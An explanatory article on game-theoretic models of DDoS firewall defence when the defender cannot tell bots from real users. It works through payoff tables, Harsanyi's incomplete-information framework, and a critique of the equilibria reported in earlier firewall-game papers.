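# Incomplete-information games for DDoS defence: setting a firewall without knowing which senders are attackers

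## Flooding attacks, unlabelled senders and the game theory needed

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker makes an online service unusable by sending it traffic from many machines at once. The defender usually cannot tell which machines belong to the attacker, and a small literature uses game theory to model the contest between them. In the basic models, real users and the attacker's machines all reach a server through a single link. The defender, who does not know which senders are which, chooses how strict to make a firewall in front of the link, while the attacker chooses how many machines to use and how fast each one should send. Researchers then look for a pair of choices that neither side would want to change.

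### What a flood does to a link

Kumar and Bhuyan (2019), in *Using game theory to model DoS attack and defence*, distinguish attacks that exploit a software flaw from flooding attacks, which send more traffic than the victim can handle. The firewall games model flooding attacks. The attacker tries to fill the bottleneck link behind the firewall, and congestion begins when total traffic exceeds that link's capacity.

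Suppose that link carries up to 1,000 megabits per second (Mbps) and real users send 600, so all their traffic gets through. Now an attacker adds 1,400. The router in front of the link receives 2,000 Mbps, can forward only half, and drops the rest. If it drops packets without regard to the sender, users get 300 of their 600 Mbps through. They may well get less, because most ordinary programs send more slowly when their packets are lost (TCP, the protocol behind much web traffic, works that way) and a flooding program need not. The server itself can be working normally throughout.

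Attackers rarely own the machines that send the flood. They usually build or rent a botnet, which is a set of computers, cameras, routers and other devices that someone has taken over with malicious software and can command together. Each device is called a bot or, in some papers, a zombie. Building or renting a botnet takes money or effort, and Kumar and Bhuyan argue that attackers now weigh this against the damage they expect to cause, and hold back when an attack isn't worth it. Game theory relies on attackers making this kind of calculation, so it is much less useful against someone who will flood a server regardless.

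The games describe traffic as flows, where a flow is the stream of packets from one sender to the protected server. A firewall can read a flow's addresses, protocol and port numbers, and it can measure the size and timing of the packets and so the bit rate. It can also read the contents if the sender has not encrypted them. It cannot directly observe whether a flow is legitimate, meaning that it comes from a real user, or rogue, meaning that the attacker sent it to fill the link. A bot that requests a web page sends much the same packets as a person who wants to read it.

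Aydeger, Manshaei and colleagues (2019) study an extreme case, the Crossfire attack, in *Strategic Defense against Stealthy Link Flooding Attacks*. The bots first use traceroute, a standard diagnostic tool, to map the routes to a target area, and the attacker picks the few links that carry most of the area's traffic. Each bot then sends a modest amount of ordinary traffic to other servers, called decoys, whose routes cross those links. The links fill and the target loses contact with its clients, although no bot has attacked it directly. Aydeger and colleagues doubt that defenders can rely on bot detection against this attack, because bots often behave like legitimate hosts.

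An older paper, *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs*, describes the same problem for websites. An attacker makes requests to the sites in a victim's name so that they flood the victim with email. Nothing in a malicious request distinguishes it from a wanted one. A site can ask the supposed requester to confirm by email, but that sends the victim another email.

A defender can also mistake real users for attackers. A flash crowd is a sudden rush of real users, for instance when concert tickets go on sale or an earthquake sends a whole city to one news site. Thousands of unfamiliar addresses request the same page within minutes, and their combined traffic exceeds what the link can carry. Blocking them denies service to real users, just as an attack would. The rate of a single flow isn't enough to identify an attacker either, since someone uploading a large video may send faster than a bot.

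So a rule strict enough to reduce the flood will usually harm some users too, and the defender must decide how much of this harm to accept. Kumar and Bhuyan complain that existing flow-based defences can detect a surge but give no guidance on where to set the threshold. They use game theory because the right threshold depends on what the attacker does, which itself depends on the threshold.

### A game with four outcomes

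A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. In security models, the payoff is normally a benefit minus a cost, according to the survey *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013).

Take some invented numbers. Real users send 100 Mbps over a link. An attack that meets no filter wipes out all of it. A filter stops the attack completely, but it also drops 20 Mbps of the users' traffic, attack or no attack. Mounting the attack costs the attacker as much as 20 Mbps of damage is worth to them. The attacker's payoffs are then:

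| | Defender does not filter | Defender filters |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker attacks** | 100 − 20 = 80 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| **Attacker stays quiet** | 0 | 20 |

The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker's payoff is 20 in the bottom right corner, so an attacker who sends little traffic still gains if the firewall is oversensitive.

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice of the other. If the defender does not filter, the attacker's best reply is to attack. If the attacker attacks, the defender should filter; but against a filter the attacker does better to stay quiet and save the expense, and against a quiet attacker the defender should switch the filter off. That leads back to the start. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', and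 none of the four cells qualifies. (In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium in unrandomised choices goes by the name of saddle point. This game has none.)

There is an equilibrium if the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the attacker attack with probability p and the defender filter with probability q. The defender will only randomise if both options cost the same on average, since otherwise the cheaper one would be better every time. Leaving the filter off costs 80p and switching it on costs 20(1 − p), so

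80p = 20(1 − p), which gives p = 1/5.

The attacker has to be indifferent as well. Attacking earns 80(1 − q) and staying quiet earns 20q, so

80(1 − q) = 20q, which gives q = 4/5.

The attacker attacks one time in five, the defender filters four times in five, and the defender's average loss is 16. The defender would lose 20 by always filtering, or 80 by never filtering, against an attacker who had noticed the pattern.

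Randomising does not reduce the users' average loss, so it gives no benefit to a network operator who cares only about customers. In equilibrium, users lose all 100 Mbps in the 4% of cases where an attack meets no filter, and 20 Mbps in the 80% of cases where the filter is on. That averages 20 Mbps, the same as under permanent filtering. The defender appears to save 4 Mbps because the attacker spends 20 units one time in five, and a zero-sum game counts that spending as the defender's gain. The same apparent saving can arise in any zero-sum model of DDoS that subtracts the cost of the botnet from the attacker's payoff.

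Similar games are common in the literature. Kumar and Bhuyan describe an earlier one in which the attacker chooses whether to attack, the defender chooses whether to defend, and the payoffs depend on the costs of attacking and defending and on the damage. It also has a mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't model a specific attack. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, gives randomised firewall rules as an example of a mixed strategy in security. Zhu also warns that equilibrium can be a poor guide when engagements are brief and both sides are still adapting. The calculation above doesn't explain how the attacker would arrive at one in five, and an attack may end before either side has learned the odds.

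### Incomplete and imperfect information

In game theory, incomplete information and imperfect information are different things, despite their similar names. The economist John Harsanyi separated them in a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967), the paper that founded the study of incomplete-information games. Information is incomplete when some player does not fully know the rules of the game: the payoffs, the strategies open to the players, or what the other players know. It is imperfect when some player does not know the moves that others, or chance, have already made.

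The four-cell game has complete but imperfect information: both players know all four numbers, but neither sees the other's choice before choosing. If the attacker could probe the firewall and see whether the filter is on before deciding, the defender's best course would be to filter always and lose 20. Hiding the setting is therefore worth 4 units, the same 4 as before.

Incomplete information is harder to handle. If the defender does not know what the attacker pays for bots, the defender's choice depends on a guess about that price. The attacker's choice then depends on a guess about the defender's guess, the defender has to guess what the attacker guessed, and so on. Harsanyi thought this infinite regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

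Harsanyi's method turns a game with incomplete information into one with complete but imperfect information, which ordinary game theory can analyse. Each player has a type, which covers everything private about that player, such as payoffs, resources and information about the others. Before anyone moves, a fictitious player, whom later authors call Nature, draws the types at random. Players learn only their own types, but they all know the probabilities used in the draw (the common prior). The original uncertainty about the rules thus becomes uncertainty about a chance move that some players cannot see. Some security papers use the two terms loosely, which is understandable because the same ignorance is "incomplete" information in the original game and "imperfect" information in the rebuilt one.

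To add incomplete information to the four-cell table, suppose the defender does not know whether there is an attacker. With probability π there is one, and the payoffs are those in the table. Otherwise only users are on the link, and they still lose 20 Mbps if the filter is on. An attacker who is present attacks with probability p. The defender's average loss is then 80πp Mbps with the filter off and 20 − 20πp Mbps with it on. The two are equal when πp = 1/5.

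If π is one half, the attacker attacks two times in five, and the defender filters four times in five as before. If π is only one tenth, filtering and not filtering can't be equally good for the defender. Even if the attacker always attacks, the defender's expected loss is 8 with the filter off and 18 with it on, so the defender never filters and the attacker, if there is one, always attacks. Each of these is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which every type plays a best reply given its beliefs, meaning the probabilities it gives to the other players' possible types. Those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability on new evidence) wherever it applies. Once π is above one fifth, raising it further doesn't change how often the defender filters. The attacker attacks less often, and the overall chance of an attack stays at one in five.

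The weak point is the assumption of a common prior. An attacker who attacks two times in five has to know that the defender assigns a one-half probability that the sender is an attacker. Card players can base such shared beliefs on the deck, but a botnet operator and a network administrator who have never met have no similar reference, and it is hard to say where they would get one. Harsanyi extended the theory to cases where players' beliefs don't come from a common prior, but security models generally assume one.

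### Which ignorance does the defender have?

Harsanyi lists three ways in which information about a game can be incomplete. Players may not know what physical result a set of choices will produce, how much somebody values a result, or which strategies somebody has available. One of his examples closely matches the problem of defending against a botnet. An army does not know how many firearms the enemy has. If an enemy strategy is defined as "fire half of them", the army cannot predict the destruction. If it is defined as "fire five hundred", the army does not know whether the enemy can do it. Both descriptions are correct, and Harsanyi shows that each reduces to ignorance about payoffs, since a strategy that a player cannot use is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it.

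For a flooded link, there are at least three things the defender might not know.

One unknown is whether a given sender is a bot or a legitimate user. Aydeger and colleagues therefore call their game one of incomplete information, "because the defender does not know with whom it is playing". In their model, Nature assigns each client a type, and the defender plays a separate game with each client. This random assignment, Harsanyi's lottery, closely describes the real situation. Harsanyi also interpreted it as drawing players at random from a population of mixed types, and the senders on a link are such a population.

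The defender may also not know how many bots there are. Whether that counts as incomplete information depends on where the bots come from. If the attacker rents them, botnet size is a move, and a defender who cannot see it has imperfect information. If the attacker already has a fixed stock, its size is part of the attacker's type and the information is incomplete. In both cases, the problem differs from labelling senders. Knowing that 20 of 40 flows come from bots would give the defender a sensible starting belief of one half for each flow, but would not identify which 20. *Proactive Population-Risk Based Defense Against Denial of Cyber-Physical Service Attacks* (2017) combines uncertainty about identity and numbers, but at an earlier stage, when a botnet is still recruiting. Someone who tries to log in to networked devices may be the rightful user or a scanning bot, and the number of devices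 that receive the attempt is also unknown.

The defender may also not know what the attacker wants or what resources it has. An extortionist who needs a shop offline for an hour will value damage differently from a rival who wants it slow all month. *Optimal Defense Strategies for DDoS Defender Using Bayesian Game Model* (2013) models a game in which neither side knows how much the other has invested. This is a Bayesian game about DDoS, but its central uncertainty is not which packets to drop. It has rather little in common with the work of Aydeger and colleagues, although a search for "incomplete information" and "DDoS" will find both.

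The firewall game that this literature builds on is harder to classify. In *On modeling and simulation of game theory-based defense mechanisms*, Wu, Shiva and colleagues (2010) model a defender who tries to block rogue traffic while letting legitimate traffic through, and an attacker who looks for the most effective sending rate or botnet size. In *Modelling and Analysis of Network Security*, Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2015) reuse this example and classify it as an incomplete-information game because the defender cannot tell rogue flows from legitimate ones. As in Harsanyi's approach, they add a player called Nature, which selects a zombie or a regular user with equal probability.

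But they then report a separate firewall setting for each type. The setting is the midpoint, the rate at which the firewall drops half of a flow. It is 228.8 Mbps for the regular user and 322 Mbps for the zombie, so the zombie gets the more lenient setting. A defender who cannot tell the two apart has no way of choosing between these settings. The result makes sense only if the defender first sees the sender's rate, 100 Mbps for the regular user and 250 Mbps for the zombie, and works out the type from it, but then the defender no longer has incomplete information when the firewall starts dropping packets.

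Without the added Nature, the firewall game has no types and no beliefs. Both sides know the link's capacity, the number of users, the users' average rate and the price of a bot, but the defender cannot see the attacker's move. By Harsanyi's definition, this is a game of complete but imperfect information. The model still accounts for unlabelled senders by limiting the firewall to one rule for every flow, based only on the flow's rate.

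## How the link and the firewall turn sending rates into delivered traffic

In the model of Wu and colleagues, the firewall first drops a share of each flow based on that flow's rate. The remaining traffic then crosses the bottleneck link to the server, and the link drops some of it if the total exceeds the link's capacity. A firewall that drops some user traffic can still leave users better off, because it also frees capacity on the link.

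The model has n users, whose rates follow a normal distribution with mean r_l, and a single attacker who controls m machines, which all send at the same rate r_A. When m is 1, this is an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which Wu and colleagues analyse separately. They assume that the defender, who cannot tell which flows come from the attacker, treats faster flows as more suspicious. They also assume that the attacker does not put a new false source address on every packet, which would prevent the firewall from measuring a sender's rate.

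The figures below are calculations from the paper's formulas. They treat every user as sending at exactly the average rate.

### The link

The total traffic arriving at the link, with no firewall, is

T = n·r_l + m·r_A.

If T is no more than the capacity B, everything gets through. If T is larger, the link passes the fraction B/T of each flow and drops the rest.

Wu and colleagues use a 2,000 Mbps link and 20 users who average 60 Mbps each, so the users send 1,200 Mbps. The attacker sends 5,000 Mbps from 22 bots, or about 227 Mbps each. Total traffic T is therefore 6,200 Mbps, and the link passes a little under a third of every flow, including 387 of the users' 1,200 Mbps.

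The equal-fraction rule describes a simple router fairly well. Such a router sends packets in the order they arrive and discards new ones when its queue is full. In an example from University of Virginia lecture slides, two flows bring 7 and 3 packets per millisecond to a switch that can forward 5. The switch forwards 3.5 from the first and 1.5 from the second, so both lose half.

Routers can instead use fair queueing, which the same slides describe. Flows take turns, so each of the two would get 2.5. In the paper's example, each of the 42 flows would get about 48 Mbps, and users would receive 952 Mbps in total with no firewall. But an attacker can exploit fair queueing by using many bots. If the same total attack came from 250 bots sending 20 Mbps each, each flow would get only 7.4 Mbps, and users would receive 148 Mbps in total, much less than the 387 they get from the simple router.

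### The firewall's drop function

The firewall drops a share F(x) of a flow whose rate is x:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − M)/B)).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for slow flows to near 1 for fast ones. At the midpoint M, the exponent is zero, so the drop share is one half. Raising M shifts the curve towards faster flows, which makes the firewall more lenient to every sender, and lowering M makes it stricter.

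The constant β controls how steep the curve is, and Wu and colleagues set it to 20. Because the formula divides by B, the same β gives a gentler curve on a bigger link. On a 2,000 Mbps link, the drop share climbs from 10% to 90% over about 440 Mbps. Users send 60 Mbps and bots send 227 Mbps, a much smaller difference, so the firewall can't treat the two groups very differently. A much larger β would bring the curve close to a hard cut-off.

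The firewall also drops some packets from every flow, however low its rate. With M = 225, a flow with a rate close to zero still loses 9.5% of its packets.

Zhang and colleagues reuse this function with ρ in place of β. They call ρ "an empirically given scaling factor" but report no measurements to support it. They print its value as −20, which in their formula would make the firewall drop a smaller share of faster flows, the opposite of what they intend. The minus sign looks like a typo, because their results match +20. For example, they report that a 250 Mbps flow loses 0.3274 of its traffic when the midpoint is 322.

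### Following two flows to the server

Take one user flow and one attack flow, and set M to 225 Mbps, the value Wu and colleagues use.

Each user sends 60 Mbps. F(60) is 0.161, so the firewall drops 16% and passes 50.3 Mbps. Each bot sends 227.3 Mbps, just above the midpoint, so the firewall drops 51% and passes 112.3 Mbps. In total, 3,478 Mbps from the 20 users and 22 bots now reaches the link, compared with 6,200 Mbps before. This still exceeds the link's capacity, but the link can now pass 57.5% of each flow, up from 32.3%.

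| Mbps | One user | One bot | All users | All bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 60 | 227.3 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Delivered with no firewall | 19.4 | 73.3 | 387 | 1,613 |
| Past the firewall, M = 225 | 50.3 | 112.3 | 1,007 | 2,472 |
| Delivered with M = 225 | 28.9 | 64.6 | 579 | 1,421 |

Users' delivered traffic rises by half, from 387 to 579 Mbps, but users still lose more than half of what they send, and bot traffic still takes up 71% of the link.

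User traffic is lost at both the firewall and the link, so the total loss is easy to miscount. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the attack, 20 bots send 250 Mbps each and the firewall's midpoint is 322. They put the users' lost bandwidth at 619 Mbps, but their formula covers only what the link drops. The firewall has already dropped another 81 Mbps of user traffic, so users lose about 700 of their 1,200 Mbps.

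Their formulas also apply the fraction B/T even when T does not exceed B. This makes no difference at the values they report, where the link is well over capacity, but it gives impossible results when the firewall is very strict. If M were 50 in the example above, the firewall would pass 570 Mbps of user traffic and the link would have spare capacity, yet the formula would give 880 Mbps reaching the server.

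The spread in users' rates has little effect on how much user traffic the firewall passes. If the standard deviation were 20 Mbps (an invented figure), the firewall would pass about 994 Mbps of user traffic instead of 1,007. However, the normal distribution effectively excludes legitimate users with very high rates. A video uploader who sends 300 Mbps would lose 68% of their traffic at the firewall, a higher share than any of the bots, but such a user is twelve standard deviations above the mean and so has almost no chance of appearing in the model.

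### What moving the midpoint does

The next table keeps the attack fixed at 22 bots and changes only M.

| Midpoint M (Mbps) | Dropped from each user | Dropped from each bot | Users' delivered traffic, under attack | Users' delivered traffic, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 0% | 0% | 387 | 1,200 |
| 400 | 3% | 15% | 430 | 1,161 |
| 225 | 16% | 51% | 579 | 1,007 |
| 116 | 36% | 75% | 764 | 764 |
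| 50 | 52% | 85% | 570 | 570 |

While the link is over capacity, a stricter firewall helps users. It drops more of their traffic, but it drops an even larger proportion of the bots' traffic, and the link divides its capacity in proportion to what gets through. Tightening the firewall stops helping at a midpoint of about 116, where the remaining traffic just fits. Any stricter setting leaves part of the link unused and discards user traffic that could have filled it.

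Against this attack, a defender who cared only about users' delivered traffic would choose a midpoint of about 116, roughly half the value in the paper. But the attacker would not keep sending 227 Mbps per bot against that firewall, and the defender's payoff in the game may not be the same as users' delivered traffic.

The last column shows how a strict firewall reduces legitimate traffic when there is no attack. The drop function contains no term for congestion, so the firewall drops the same share of a 60 Mbps flow whether the link is full or nearly empty. With M = 225 and no attacker, users lose 193 Mbps without any benefit. The same problem appears in Zhang and colleagues' example of a regular user, where eight new legitimate flows of 100 Mbps join 20 flows of 60 Mbps. The link could carry the total of exactly 2,000 Mbps, but with their midpoint of 228.8, only about 1,640 Mbps gets past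 the firewall.

*Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* proposes that a router wait for congestion before it restricts anyone. The router would then test the fastest flows, checking among other things whether a flow is unresponsive, meaning that it fails to slow down when the router drops more of its packets. This test doesn't rely on speed alone, so it could in principle distinguish a flooding program from a fast upload that does slow down.

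Wu and colleagues' formulas omit this difference and keep every sender's rate fixed, however much of its traffic is lost. That may be accurate for bots, but it is too optimistic for users, because TCP would slow them down. If each user halved their rate to 30 Mbps under attack, the firewall at M = 225 would deliver about 350 Mbps of user traffic, not 579. Without a firewall, 214 Mbps would get through, so the firewall still helps, but users fare much worse than in the basic calculation. Bedi, Roy and Shiva (2011), in *Game theory-based defense mechanisms against DDoS attacks on TCP/TCP-friendly flows*, later built a similar static game for TCP and for flows that behave like it.

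### The firewall can help only against bots that are faster than users

Once the link is over capacity, the users' share of it depends on how much higher a percentage of traffic the firewall passes for users than for bots. In the example, it passes 84% of a user's traffic and 49% of a bot's, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. This advantage comes entirely from the difference in their sending rates, 60 Mbps for a user and 227 Mbps for a bot.

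If the attacker sends the same 5,000 Mbps at 60 Mbps per bot, it needs about 83 bots. Users and bots then send at the same rate, so F is the same for both and the ratio is 1 for every midpoint M. The link stays over capacity for any M of zero or more, so users get 387 Mbps across that range, the same as with no firewall.

If the bots send more slowly than the users, the firewall does harm. With 250 bots at 20 Mbps each and M = 225, it drops 11% of each bot's traffic and 16% of each user's. Users then receive 370 Mbps, 17 Mbps less than with the firewall off. The firewall treats faster flows as more suspicious, but here the faster flows are the legitimate ones, and the defender can't see this from any single flow. In the model, only the cost of the extra bots discourages the attacker from using many slow bots.

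At the other extreme, if the attacker sent all 5,000 Mbps from one machine, the firewall would drop practically all of it. Users would then lose only the 16% of their traffic that the firewall drops anyway. A single machine has to send far more slowly to get anything through.

A fake source address can make a fast bot look slow. Zhang and colleagues describe their attacker's machines as sending packets with fake addresses. The model still applies if each bot keeps the same fake address, because the firewall can add up its packets and measure a rate. If the bots change address with every packet, the firewall registers a huge number of senders that each send almost nothing, and it drops only the minimum 9.5% from each of them. By the same formulas, users would then get 364 Mbps, again less than with no firewall.

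Attackers do use random false addresses. In *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues study these attacks through network telescopes, ranges of unused internet addresses where researchers record whatever arrives. The victim replies to the false addresses, and some of the replies land in the telescope. They calculate that a one-minute attack of 1,000 packets per second has about a 60% chance of showing up in a telescope of 65,536 addresses. They also point out that false addresses can help an attacker get round traffic filters, a possibility that Wu and colleagues exclude by assumption.

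False addresses don't always defeat a rate-based firewall. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compares industry and academic assessments of both direct-path and reflection-amplification DDoS attacks. In a direct-path attack, the attacker's machines send straight to the victim. In a reflection-amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers with the victim's address as the source, and the servers send larger replies to the victim. These replies carry the servers' real addresses, so the victim's firewall can measure each server's rate. As before, this helps only if the servers send faster than the users do.

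## Payoffs and the equilibrium of the basic firewall game

A firewall midpoint of about 116 delivers the most user traffic against 22 bots that each send 227 Mbps, but Wu and colleagues report an equilibrium midpoint of 225. Their defender has a different aim, which could explain the gap, but their printed formulas don't lead to 225 either. The source of the figure matters because the paper is a common starting point for work on these games, with 58 citations in Scopus according to Wu and colleagues' institutional record.

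### What each side gains and loses

The attacker's payoff has three terms:

V = w_b·v_b + w_n·v_n − w_c·m.

The first, v_b, is the attacker's share of the traffic that leaves the firewall. If r_A′ and r_l′ are the rates at which a bot's flow and a user's flow leave the firewall, then

v_b = m·r_A′ / (m·r_A′ + n·r_l′).

On an overloaded link this is also the attacker's share of the bandwidth, because the link drops the same fraction of every flow. The second term, v_n, is the share of users lost. A user counts as lost when congestion would leave them with less than some minimum rate. The third term is the cost of the m bots.

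The weights turn these quantities into points on one scale. In the worked example, both damage terms have a weight of 1,000, so an attacker who captured the whole link would earn 1,000 points from the first term. Each bot subtracts 10 points, so an extra bot is worth having if it raises either share by more than one percentage point.

The abstract calls the game non-zero-sum, but in the worked example the defender's payoff is −V. The defender therefore wants V to be small, and can reduce it only by setting the midpoint M.

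An earlier DDoS game, in Liu (2005), defines separate payoffs for the attacker and the defender. The attacker's payoff is 0.2 times the fraction of the link that attack traffic occupies, plus 0.8 times the fraction of wanted bandwidth that the user fails to get. The defender's payoff, with the weights from the simulations, is 0.4 times the fraction of wanted bandwidth that the user does get, minus 0.1 times the fraction of the link that attack traffic occupies. Each user packet that fails to arrive directly lowers the defender's payoff, wherever it was dropped.

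### The reported saddle point

The attack in Wu and colleagues' example totals 5,000 Mbps, so the number of bots also fixes the rate of each. A saddle point is then a pair (m\*, M\*) that satisfies two conditions:

V(m, M\*) ≤ V(m\*, M\*) for every botnet size m, and

V(m\*, M\*) ≤ V(m\*, M) for every midpoint M.

The first condition means that the attacker can't gain by changing the botnet, and the second means that the defender can't reduce the damage by moving the midpoint. Wu and colleagues report a saddle point at m = 22 and M = 225, where r_A is about 227 Mbps and the payoff is 704.

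The second condition is easy to check by holding the attack fixed and varying M, as the next table does using the printed formulas. The table assumes that users' rates have a standard deviation of 20 Mbps and that a user needs at least 10 Mbps. These two figures affect only the user-loss column, where the values are small.

| Midpoint M (Mbps) | Attack share × 1,000 | Users lost × 1,000 | Total damage | Payoff V, after 220 for bots | User traffic actually delivered (Mbps) |
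|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 806 | 74 | 880 | 660 | 387 |
| 400 | 785 | 50 | 835 | 615 | 430 |
| 225 | 711 | 17 | 727 | 507 | 579 |
| 116 | 618 | 6 | 624 | 404 | 764 |
| 100 | 604 | 5 | 609 | 389 | 718 |
| 50 | 560 | 4 | 564 | 344 | 570 |
| 0 | 523 | 3 | 526 | 306 | 425 |

The damage falls with each row down the table. Lowering M from 225 to 100 would cut it from about 727 points to 609, so 225 isn't a best reply to 22 bots. The drop function still works when M is negative (the firewall then drops more than half of even the slowest flow), and the damage keeps falling towards about 440 as the firewall comes close to dropping everything.

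The reported payoff of 704 doesn't match the formulas either, which give 507 at the reported point. A bot cost of 1 instead of 10 would give 705, close enough to suggest an error in one of the printed numbers. At that cost, though, the first condition would fail, because the attacker could earn about 777 by spreading the same traffic over 40 bots. With the stated cost of 10, the attacker's side of the equilibrium holds up well, since at M = 225 the attacker earns 508 with 23 bots and 507 with 22, but there is a problem on the defender's side.

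### Why the damage falls as the firewall gets stricter

In the example, the firewall passes a fraction 1/(1 + exp((x − M)/100)) of a flow with rate x. A bot's flow therefore gets through less well than a user's, by the ratio

R = (1 + exp((r_l − M)/100)) / (1 + exp((r_A − M)/100)).

Lowering M multiplies both exponentials by the same factor. When bots are faster than users, the denominator contains the larger exponential, so the denominator grows proportionally more and R falls, from 0.59 at M = 225 to 0.39 at M = 116. The attacker's share of traffic also falls, because it depends on M only through R.

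A stricter firewall also reduces the user-loss term, because less traffic reaches the link, the link drops less, and fewer users end up below the minimum. Both damage terms fall with M whenever r_A exceeds r_l, whatever positive weights they are given. This condition holds at the reported point, where a bot sends nearly four times as fast as a user.

The formula has no penalty for user traffic that the firewall itself drops. Wu and colleagues describe the user-loss term as including that traffic, but the printed term starts from the rate at which a user sends and reduces it only for congestion on the link. A firewall that discards nearly all user traffic therefore appears to lose almost no users. Wu and colleagues may have used a different formula in their code. Their result has a midpoint well inside the range, which suggests that something in the program penalised a very strict firewall,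 and the unexplained 704 also points to a difference between program and paper.

The simplest way to add the firewall's drops to the user-loss term is to count a user as lost when less than 10 Mbps survives both the firewall and the link. With this change, the best nonnegative midpoint M is still zero rather than 225. At M = 0, only about 3% of users count as lost, because a user who sends 60 Mbps and gets 21 Mbps through is above the minimum.

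Counting users instead of traffic hides a lot of harm. At M = 225, the printed term gives a loss of 1.7% of users, or a third of one user among 20, while users as a group lose 52% of the traffic they send. The minimum rate might suit a phone call, which either works or doesn't, but it is a poor measure for a large download, where the user notices any loss.

Zhang and colleagues changed this term when they reused the example. They measure damage in Mbps, as the bandwidth that attack traffic occupies plus the user traffic that the link drops, so the same problem recurs. By their formulas, the damage is 2,120 Mbps at their reported midpoint of 322, and the defender could cut it to 1,747 Mbps against the same attack by moving the midpoint to 225.

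The paper's calculation for a regular user has no stable midpoint. The user's payoff is the traffic that gets past the firewall, and the defender's payoff has the same absolute value. If it also has the same sign, the defender gains by raising M without limit. If it has the opposite sign, as in a zero-sum game, the defender gains by dropping the user's requests. The reported value of 228.8 is not the best choice in either case.

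### A defender who counts delivered traffic

A simple fix is to have the defender maximise D, the user traffic that reaches the server. This penalises each lost user packet once, whether the firewall or the link dropped it.

For a fixed attack, the best midpoint is where the filtered traffic just fits the link, about 116 in the example. Let U be the user traffic that leaves the firewall and T the total traffic that leaves it. Both rise with the midpoint M. While T is above the link capacity B, users receive D = B·U/T, and lowering M raises D if bots send faster than users. Once T is below B, D = U, and lowering M reduces D. T increases steadily with M, from almost nothing to the full 6,200 Mbps, so it equals the capacity of 2,000 Mbps at exactly one midpoint. For Zhang and colleagues' attack, the same rule gives a midpoint of about 133 and delivers 811 Mbps to users, compared with 499 Mbps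 at their setting of 322.

A defender could find this point without knowing which senders are bots, or how many there are, by measuring the total traffic leaving the firewall and lowering M until that total fits the link. If there is no attack, the users' 1,200 Mbps already fits, so the rule leaves the firewall open. The defender must assume that bots send faster than users, but an attacker who knows the rule has a strong incentive to slow the bots to the users' rate.

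A small error in the midpoint is tolerable. In the example, users lose 19 Mbps if the midpoint is 10 Mbps too high and 28 Mbps if it is 10 Mbps too low, so it is better to err on the lenient side. Real systems already do something similar. In pushback, the defence that Liu's game models, congested routers limit the traffic responsible and ask the routers upstream to do the same. Pushback's default settings let the limited traffic exceed the link's capacity by about 5%, so that the link drops no more than 5% of what reaches it. With the same allowance, this firewall would have a midpoint of about 125 Mbps and deliver about 748 Mbps of user traffic.

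### How much the defender should care about attack traffic

The repaired objective counts attack traffic that gets through only where it displaces users. This is right for an operator whose only concern is the link, but it may be wrong for one who pays for every gigabyte or whose server has to do a lot of computation for each request.

Near M = 116, if the link has spare capacity, raising the midpoint by 1 Mbps lets through about 2.8 Mbps more user traffic and 9.3 Mbps more attack traffic. The defender should therefore keep the link full as long as 1 Mbps of attack traffic does less harm than losing about 0.3 Mbps of user traffic. Under Liu's weights, it does as much harm as losing 0.15 Mbps of user traffic, so filling the link remains the best policy. If the harm were above 0.3, the defender should leave some capacity unused.

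The exact definition of the attack term also matters, as the next table shows. In every row, the attack uses the same 22 bots and M has a minimum of zero.

| What the defender is trying to do | Best midpoint (Mbps) | User traffic delivered (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the printed payoff | 0 | 425 |
| The same, with firewall drops included when counting lost users | 0 | 425 |
| Maximise delivered user traffic | 116 | 764 |
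| Maximise the defender's payoff with Liu's weights | 116 | 764 |
| Minimise the attacker's share of filtered traffic plus the share of user traffic not delivered, equally weighted | 116 | 764 |
| The same, but with attack traffic as a share of link capacity | 14 | 464 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attack traffic is divided by the link's capacity or by the total traffic on it. The two measures agree when the link is full. When the link has spare room, dropping more traffic reduces the attacker's share of capacity much faster than its share of the traffic, so a defender who uses the share of capacity leaves half the link empty. Users then get 464 Mbps, less than at Wu and colleagues' setting of 225. A modeller could easily choose either measure without expecting the answer to change from 116 to 14.

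### The same objective when attackers are known

Research on filtering known attackers had already used an objective close to the repaired one. *Optimal Filtering of Malicious IP Sources* (Soldo, Markopoulou and Argyraki, 2008) studies a router that can block individual addresses or whole groups of neighbouring addresses. In the flooding version of the problem, the router must block enough traffic for the rest to fit the link, while blocking as little legitimate traffic as possible. Attack traffic matters in this objective only because it takes up capacity.

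The defender in Soldo and colleagues' model knows much more than the one in the firewall game, because they assume that some other system, such as an intrusion detector, has accurately identified the malicious addresses. The difficulty is a shortage of filters, because routers keep them in expensive memory and an attack can have far more sources than a router has filters. Blocking a whole group of addresses saves filters but cuts off any real users in the group. Finding the best combination of filters is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

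With only 22 bots, filters would not be scarce. The users' 1,200 Mbps leaves 800 Mbps of the link free, enough for three bots at 227 Mbps each. The router could block the other 19 and users would lose nothing. The rate-based firewall, which must apply one rule to all flows, delivers at most 764 Mbps against the same attack. The difference of 436 Mbps is the user traffic lost because the defender does not know who the bots are, given this drop function and this attack.

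A defender at the other extreme doesn't try to distinguish between senders. *Optimal Source-Based Filtering of Malicious Traffic* (2010) uses uniform rate-limiting as its baseline. This common response to DDoS attacks drops the same fraction of every incoming connection. An overloaded link does this anyway, so uniform rate-limiting would deliver 387 Mbps in the example. The rate-based firewall recovers a little under half of the gap between 387 Mbps and the full 1,200, as long as the bots keep sending fast.

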